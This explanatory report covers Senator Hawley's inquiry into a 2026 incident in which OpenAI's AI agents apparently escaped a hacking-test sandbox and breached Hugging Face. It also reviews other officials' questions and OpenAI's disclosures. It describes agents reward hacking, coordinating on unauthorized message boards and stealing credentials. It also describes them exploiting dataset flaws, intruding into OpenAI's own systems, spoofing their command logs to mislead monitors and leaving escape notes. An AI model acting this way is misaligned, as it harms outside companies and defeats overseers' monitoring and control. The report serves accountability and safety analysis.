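# Hawley's sixteen questions to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face breach

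## The July 2026 breach and the letter it led to

On September 9, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an investigation into a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. During a test in July, the agents had escaped a closed environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter, Hawley asked Altman 16 questions, requested a wide array of documents about the breach and OpenAI's internal policies, and gave the company until October 1. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from the report on its internal investigation.

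OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI is one of its customers, and the chip maker Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, according to *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

### Hacking tests and why they run in isolation

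An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for days. OpenAI runs evaluations before it releases a model. These are tests of what the model can do, and some measure how well it can hack. The evaluation behind the breach, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a piece of software and a particular weakness in it. The agent must use that weakness to attack the software and retrieve a "flag", a code that serves as proof of success.

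OpenAI runs this evaluation with some of its safeguards off. The models it sells come with filters that block high-risk hacking requests, and a test with those filters on would measure the filters as much as the model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the company wants to know the most a model could do so it can design suitable safeguards before release.

The result is a capable model with instructions to attack software and few restraints, so the test environment has to contain it. OpenAI runs the tests on virtual computers in the cloud, which it calls sandboxes, separate from its internal network and the public internet. This isolation also protects the test, since an agent with internet access can look for the answers. But the isolation was never complete, because agents could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents working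 on unrelated tasks shared that service.

Two models took part in the breach. The main one was a research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration among agents. A small number of staff used it for research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. IM1 is comparable in scale to the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public but ran with reduced safeguards in the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that IM1 powered about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the breach with data supplied by OpenAI.

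### From a test to an attack

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs as early as May. On July 7, the company restarted its hacking evaluations after an interruption. Tens of thousands of agents took part, and many were assigned tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. Instead, they looked for ways to get a passing score without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

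On the evening of July 8, one stuck agent left a request for help at a spot on OpenAI's infrastructure where other agents could read it, and others replied. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it as a message board and had sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. Of the tasks they discussed on the board during the breach, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

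Through the board, agents that had been cheating separately began to work more like an organization. They divided up the work, shared tools and asked one another to hold off during delicate steps. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances at their task because the results would help the others. The coordination was patchy, and agents sometimes blocked each other's work or ignored requests to stop.

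Also on July 8, agents got past the controls and reached the public internet. By then, they could already produce the right flag for any of their tasks, because agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags within hours of the board's first message. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent found the flag through the intended weakness. They concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check. The agents went on to attack another company, but OpenAI writes that this did not raise their scores.

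Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) first described the breach in July, it wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning, found that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This explanation fits the evidence better, because an agent that already holds the flag and is confident that no legitimate solution exists has little use for an answer key. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test without solving it.

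On July 9 an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and agents later used the application as a base for attacks. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On July 11 agents used credentials of this kind, together with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's software, to get into the servers that run its live service. By that afternoon they were running their own commands there, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. On July 12, less than 13 hours after first getting into one server, they gained administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters and gathered credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

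OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face server processes that handle datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. IM1 did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-ins on another server and copied a few rows of private evaluation data into a public dataset.

The agents could tell that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. Models of this type write out their reasoning before they act, and in these notes agents described the attack as outside their task and probably unauthorized. A few left the board for that reason, and one or two tried to obstruct the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% soon took part.

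The attack began to weaken on the morning of July 12. Many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the break-in had yielded little that would help deceive a scorer. Meanwhile, Hugging Face's security team had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it.

### How large the breach was

The usual figures for the scale of the breach come from two investigations that counted different things. Wijk and colleagues counted agents and found that roughly 1,200 used the message board between July 8 and July 13, that these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a copy of the board, with some 1.2 million entries (mostly fragments of files), and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work.

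The investigators could not have read all of that in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that these agents made mistakes, some of which they may not have noticed. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the log of its own actions at some point, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. To check how much activity the transcripts covered, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimate from this that the agents in their set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts are missing small pieces, so they record only a bit over 90% of that activity. The totals are therefore approximate, but a large undercount of the board's users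 seems unlikely.

Hugging Face's forensic report, excerpted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. The true number may be higher, because the report covers only the actions the company managed to recover. Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face's systems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the four and a half days include the escape from OpenAI and the takeover of the outside system used as a launchpad, and the intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's report describes a single autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, while Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's internal records, could distinguish about 700 agents.

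### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion into part of the company's live systems from start to finish. The intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. When it tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

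OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had accessed any OpenAI data. On July 19 its security monitoring raised an alert, not directly related to Hugging Face, about unusual activity in its research systems. Agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal network, and that day they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs and to investigate.

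On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials in its own clean-up and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. So OpenAI discovered its part in the breach about a week after the last action that Hugging Face recovered, through a second intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems.

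On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. On July 28 OpenAI clarified that the second model, which it later named IM1, was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. By then it had withdrawn the prototype from research use, and it had stopped all training of it on July 25.

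In its July 28 update, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI added that agents in other evaluations had entered a few more accounts, and that it had so far found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. On August 26, it published the account of its internal investigation (the August report), and Wijk and colleagues published their own account the same day.

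Hawley's letter followed two weeks later. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes him as acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence". Hawley, who chairs the Subcommittee on Disaster Management of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, linked the breach to the "existential risk of new AI products". In September 2025, as chair of a Judiciary subcommittee, he had demanded documents from OpenAI and other companies about the harm that chatbots may do to children (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

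## What lawmakers and state officials had asked by early September

Other officials had questioned OpenAI about the breach before Hawley did. By September 9, the leaders of a House subcommittee had requested a briefing, 15 state attorneys general had asked the company to keep its records, and Alabama had issued a subpoena. Twenty-nine House Democrats had also sent 23 questions and received a reply that their leader rejected.

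Hawley differed from the House members mainly in that he sent his 16 questions as a subcommittee chairman from the majority party. The House subcommittee chairman who wrote to OpenAI had sent no list of questions, and the members who did send one belonged to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena.

### Early calls for an investigation

On July 29, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a congressional hearing. According to Common Dreams, he did so after Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that OpenAI's model had exploited a customer's code on Modal's platform.

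On July 31, dozens of advocacy groups and academics urged Congress to open an investigation immediately. Their letter, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), argued that the breach arose from OpenAI's decisions about the test environment, the agents' objectives and the safeguards. It also asked Congress to consider binding rules, because a voluntary scheme cannot force a company to take part. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* noted that a Republican Congress might not act on the advice of liberal-leaning groups. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reported that a separate coalition asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation.

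### The bipartisan request for a briefing

Also on July 31, Representatives Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez wrote to Altman. Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Ramirez, of Illinois, is its senior Democrat. They asked only for a briefing, which they wanted as soon as possible, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

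In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, Ogles and Ramirez were worried because the models had overcome controls meant to prevent this kind of activity and OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also wrote that attackers can get around safety filters, while the same filters can stop defenders from using a model to study an attack, as Hugging Face had found when commercial models refused to help it.

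Ogles and Ramirez's request for a briefing was cooperative in tone. They wrote that they looked forward to working with industry, set no deadline and requested no documents. Such briefings are usually private, so even a thorough one might have told the public nothing. But a subcommittee chairman was behind the request, and on August 10 The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* described it as the only formal request so far with a committee's backing.

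### The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena

On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 other Republican attorneys general sent Altman a much harsher letter. The group included the attorney general of Missouri, Hawley's state. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not name specific statutes. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird accused the company of playing down the breach and being vague in public.

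The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. According to the text that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, these covered the breach itself, how OpenAI discovered it, and the company's internal investigation. They also covered:

- every earlier case in which an OpenAI model or agent had entered a computer system without authorization;
- every use of ExploitGym to test an OpenAI model;
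- any complaint or recommendation about extra safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring;
- any notes that an agent had left for later versions of itself.

The last item came from a July 24 Reuters report, which the attorneys general quoted at length. Reuters reported that one agent had left instructions for how agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. A week later, House Democrats also asked OpenAI about both claims.

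A request to preserve records puts a company on notice but does not oblige it to hand them over. The attorneys general warned that if a lawsuit followed, OpenAI could face penalties for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity.

The states' most far-reaching request was that OpenAI stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. A halt would have removed the immediate danger, but OpenAI would have lost the results it uses to design safeguards. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company said in mid-August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, which fell short of the states' request.

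Alabama then went further on its own, issuing OpenAI a subpoena on August 20 to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced it on August 24. OpenAI had until September 14 to comply with the subpoena's 16 requests.

One of the 16 goes well beyond the breach. Alabama wants the names of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a safety concern about any evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those people may know what warnings OpenAI received, which could make them valuable witnesses. But employees who spoke up in confidence may not want the company to give their names to a state investigator.

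OpenAI cannot ignore a subpoena as it could a letter, but this subpoena's legal basis is narrow. The Next Web found that its 17 pages cite no federal law and no privacy or data-breach statute. Consumer-protection law is an awkward fit for a break-in at another company, carried out mostly by a model that OpenAI never sold.

OpenAI responded that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a spokesperson promised to share a technical report with "relevant government authorities" and to publish the findings. The August report appeared two days later.

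A larger state investigation had begun before the breach. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12 for a coalition of 42 states. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that the subpoena covered a wide range of topics and that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

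### Casar's 23 questions

The most detailed of these requests came on August 10 from Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. Twenty-seven other House Democrats, including Ramirez, signed their letter to Altman. They told OpenAI to publish its logs of what the agents had done during the incident and to answer 23 numbered questions by August 24. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the full letter.

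The members' first question was about the timeline, including when the test began, when the agent first tried to get past OpenAI's security, and when it reached the internet and then Hugging Face's internal systems. They asked when and how OpenAI first learned of the breach, whether Hugging Face had detected it first, and when OpenAI fully stopped the agent. They also asked what data the models had accessed, kept or exposed.

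Other questions concerned whether OpenAI had been negligent, a possibility Casar and Matsui raised in their opening paragraph. They asked at what point the company could have halted the breach and what that would have taken, whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned of the risk, and whether anyone was monitoring the agent. They also cited reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, and asked whether this was true.

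The members also suspected the breach was part of a pattern. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed that during its tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, had identified another case in which models reached the internet. So the members asked how many times in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

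Two questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The members asked how and when OpenAI had classified the models in the breach, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. According to the members, in February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated high risk for cybersecurity without certain safeguards against misaligned behavior, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. They said OpenAI acknowledged that same month that it had no robust tests for this autonomy.

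The members also wanted evidence to judge why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They asked for the models' instructions, scoring incentives and written reasoning, including any thoughts about avoiding detection or shutdown. They asked how many previously unknown software flaws the models had found and whether OpenAI had reported them to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

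Altman had said in a podcast interview that OpenAI "paused training" after the breach, and the members asked whether he meant all models or only the prototype. They also asked whether the company's next model came from the same family and, in their last question, what OpenAI still did not know.

Casar's office sent two more letters that day. One contained similar questions for Anthropic, a rival company whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In the other, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings immediately and wrote that the heads of the largest AI companies "should answer questions under oath". The Democrats needed Johnson because members of the minority cannot call a hearing or compel a witness. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Meta the same day and told them to pause development.

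### OpenAI's reply and Casar's answer

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline and five days after it published the August report. It referred Casar and Matsui largely to material already public: the August report, the outside investigators' findings, technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and a talk OpenAI gave on August 6 at the Black Hat security conference.

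According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI also said it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. It would watch more closely which tools its systems use and what steps they take, and its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". For the time being, shutdown still depended on researchers and security engineers, who receive an alert and pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

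OpenAI did not provide the logs. On September 2, Casar wrote back that the response was "insufficient" and that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. With the logs, outsiders could have checked OpenAI's account, but publishing them in full would have carried risks because the agents had shared working credentials and attack tools on the message board. Casar did not discuss in his letter whether OpenAI could remove the credentials and tools first or show the logs to Congress in private.

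Casar's complaint about the scope of the outside investigation is harder to answer. The investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13 (Casar, 2026), which excluded the agents' first use of message boards in May and the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. His claim that agents faked records of their actions to avoid detection is weaker, since the investigators had found only small and obvious trials of this.

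Casar then listed questions that OpenAI had still not answered. Several asked for facts that the company should have had on file:

- how often its models had reached the internet without authorization;
- how it had classified the models in the breach under its Preparedness Framework;
- how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorized limits;
- whether it had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency;
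- what had become of the credentials and data that the models took.

On the first of these, a footnote in OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but gave no count. Casar also wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the reports of disconnected monitoring, and that nobody had released the agents' actual instructions. He asked again whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized action the models took, and how it knew.

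Casar's request that OpenAI commit to guardrails that "guarantee no recurrence" was less reasonable, because no company could honestly promise that while its methods for controlling models remain imperfect. He also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before such guardrails exist. He said the reply addressed neither point.

Casar did not repeat his questions about when the breach began, when OpenAI learned of it and when it stopped the agents. The omission suggests that the August publications had largely settled the timeline, though his list was not exhaustive and he still expected full answers to all 23 questions. The remaining dispute was mostly about OpenAI's wider record and its refusal to release the underlying evidence.

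Casar also called Anthropic's response insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), because the company had also withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. He gave OpenAI and Anthropic until September 15. When Hawley wrote to Altman on September 9, OpenAI already had two deadlines the following week, Alabama's on Monday and Casar's on Tuesday.

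## What OpenAI's August report disclosed and withheld

OpenAI published its August report as a blog post and a 37-page technical report, and neither has a passage marked as redacted. Hawley's complaint that OpenAI "redacted many important details" therefore does not fit that report if taken literally. The marked redactions are in the report by Wijk and colleagues, from which OpenAI could remove anything not already public.

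But Kapko describes Hawley's charge more broadly, as withholding important details, and that charge is largely right. OpenAI left out who made key decisions and why, and it excluded the events before and after the breach from the outside investigation. A spokesperson responded to Hawley that the company had published a detailed report, which is also true. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in July to publish its findings "for everyone".

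### How much OpenAI disclosed

The technical report gives the most detail on how the agents broke into other systems. It ends with a table of nearly 70 events between April 20 and July 20, timed to the minute.

OpenAI also explains the main attack on Hugging Face in enough detail for a specialist to follow. First, an agent uploaded a dataset file that listed a private file on Hugging Face's server as the source of its contents. When Hugging Face's software opened the dataset to show its first rows, it returned the private file, which held credentials. Agents then used a second flaw to make the server run commands hidden in a dataset's description. This let them install a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and posted the results there.

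Some of the disclosures reflect badly on OpenAI. During the July 19 intrusion into the company's own systems, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from one of its cloud services. These included credentials for its security monitoring tool. Some of the agents in that intrusion ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model. Casar had asked whether the next model came from the same family as the prototype behind the breach, but OpenAI did not say whether IM1 also belonged to Astra's family.

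The August report also partly explains the models' behavior. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models at work and found that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the software into its answer and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Over one training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents also rose sharply.

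The two parts of the August report differ on the motive for the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions to their tasks. In the blog post, it also points to the agents' beliefs about the scorer. The blog post's account is closer to what Wijk and colleagues found, so the technical report alone is less accurate on this point.

### The remedies and the pause in training

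On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also removed the software-package service that agents had used to exchange messages and reach the internet from its test environments. The company is putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single failure should no longer let an agent out.

OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to notice trouble sooner. Other AI models read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm if they find a problem. The company already used this monitoring on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI says its current monitors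 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. But OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved the monitors used in its investigation, so testing them on the same breach may overstate how well they work.

Greenblatt wrote that the AI models that helped the investigators often missed key details or got things wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, argues that AI monitors may not be very effective either. The comparison is inexact, since spotting a plan to hack another company in one agent's notes is easier than reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days.

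More seriously, newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and disclosed that it was "less monitorable".

OpenAI also tested the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Under those conditions, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but OpenAI deliberately turns off some safeguards in its hacking tests.

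Other changes address the causes more directly. In training, OpenAI will reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, and it is teaching them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. It is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a test.

As one remedy, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. By August 26 some research was slowly resuming, but the company's largest planned run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Casar had asked what Altman meant by "paused training." He probably meant a pause that went beyond the prototype but did not cover every model.

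OpenAI set no date for starting the largest run and did not say what results would justify it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company has met its own conditions when it goes ahead.

### What OpenAI redacted

OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators let them describe the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, and the reason it usually gave was intellectual property. According to Wijk and colleagues, it removed or restricted:

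- some figures, including details of how much work agents could do before their runs ended;
- some background on how it had trained and used IM1;
- the agents' raw reasoning, limited to 30 excerpts in public, compared with more than 100 in the version the investigators gave OpenAI;
- part of the method for estimating how much activity was missing from the records.

The investigators paraphrased some of the reasoning they could not quote. They stated at the top of their report that, apart from the cuts they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the questions they studied and leaves open whether some of the noted cuts were important.

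One of OpenAI's cuts makes a calculation impossible to check. When an agent's virtual computer reset, the record of its recent work could disappear. Wijk and colleagues calculated that records of 7.5% of the agents' activity had been lost this way, decided that this was too high and settled on 3 to 4%. OpenAI removed their reasons for lowering the figure, but the omission matters little because a separate check gave a consistent result.

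The missing background on IM1 probably matters more. The August report says only that OpenAI trained IM1 for persistence and collaboration, "among other capabilities". An outsider would want to know how its training differed from that of the models OpenAI sells, to judge whether another model might behave the same way.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI left information out of its report without indicating where. Some of the omissions are minor, such as the name of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where the agents kept credentials and attack files in a customer's account. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the use of that account, so naming the service would add little to the public's understanding of the breach.

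A more important omission is the text of the agents' instructions. Forlini (2026) noted its absence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and got no reply from OpenAI about it. Wijk and colleagues, who describe the instructions but do not reproduce them, found that OpenAI had told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. These instructions help explain why the agents expected a check that OpenAI never ran. The exact wording would show whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay out of other companies' systems.

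Forlini also found OpenAI's technical report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems. That criticism is fair, though OpenAI's blog post partly makes up for the lack of detail with more than 20 excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning.

The report's largest gap concerns decisions by people at OpenAI. The company admits that "an internal team" saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp the board's significance. It does not identify the team or say whom the team told. It also does not say who approved restarting the hacking tests or what they knew at the time. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argued that these are now the useful questions, because OpenAI has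 already published a detailed timeline.

OpenAI explains that the technical report deals with technical lessons and that the company is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs. That was reasonable five weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the breach, but it did not commit to publishing the results of the review.

OpenAI's August report may also have left out other places where its agents met. In his letter, Blumenthal cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The report does not mention the site, though the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June.

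OpenAI could argue that the site had nothing to do with Hugging Face, but the August report does cover earlier message boards on OpenAI's own systems. The company describes improvised communication during training as rare, but several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had had a general tendency to create unauthorized message boards since at least May.

Finally, nobody has explained why the attack weakened. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs. According to Kahn, the investigators thought OpenAI might have shut down these tests without realizing what the agents were doing. If so, luck did much to limit the damage. OpenAI should be able to find out from its own records whether this happened.

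### What the outside investigators could examine

According to Kapko, Hawley also complained that the outside investigators "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". The complaint is accurate, and the investigators had written much the same.

On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, the collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, ExploitGym's role. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated the breach and what it planned to change.

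The scope was narrower than METR had recommended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted such investigations to establish the "motives" behind an AI system's misbehavior and how training and use had produced them. Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' motives but not what had produced them.

Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, the last week of the period that Casar had criticized as too short, June 26 to July 13. The investigators saw only one agent's transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first message board on July 6. Blumenthal, citing a New York Times report of September 3, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week.

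The investigators' access improved a great deal within that week because they kept asking for more. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, when it provided about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators asked for fuller records on August 3, OpenAI replied that collecting them would take substantial time and invited the investigators back to work with the records they already had.

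On that second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages to the agents that had sent them and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then arranged a third visit, on August 15 and 16, and supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, which together with the first set covered nearly everything on the board. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which was one of the investigation's most worrying findings.

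The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run experiments on IM1, which the company had encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers too. OpenAI had copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough access to its systems to alter the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had done so but could not rule it out.

The investigators also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this had affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI commented on the emphasis and tone of their drafts as well as on what to remove. It did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

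The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled the scope of their work and much of what they could publish. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The objection to the terms is reasonable, but the accusation is too harsh on the final result, given how much more data OpenAI provided by the third visit.

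### What they found that OpenAI had not reported

The investigators still disclosed things that OpenAI had not. They searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found none that had, and at most six that briefly considered it.

They also described how agents learned to falsify their records. An agent's transcript normally shows each command it runs and the result. Some agents broke out of their virtual computers and replaced part of the software that carries out commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. In one of the small trials that Wijk and colleagues found, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST".

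OpenAI, however, writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded whatever came back, including false results. But a monitor that trusted those results would still be wrong about what the agent had done. The trick was visible in these cases because the agents discussed it in their written reasoning and the transcript showed the steps to set it up. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

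### Whether OpenAI had good reasons to withhold

OpenAI had good reasons to withhold some of the evidence from the public. The message board contains credentials, attack tools and private data, and OpenAI expects criminals to refine the agents' methods and use them in deliberate attacks.

The danger of revealing unfixed flaws is a weaker reason for withholding details, at least about the main weaknesses used in the attack. OpenAI had reported the flaws in its package service to JFrog, which makes the service, and helped test the fixes. It then described several of the flaws in the August report. Hugging Face had already published code from the attack in July.

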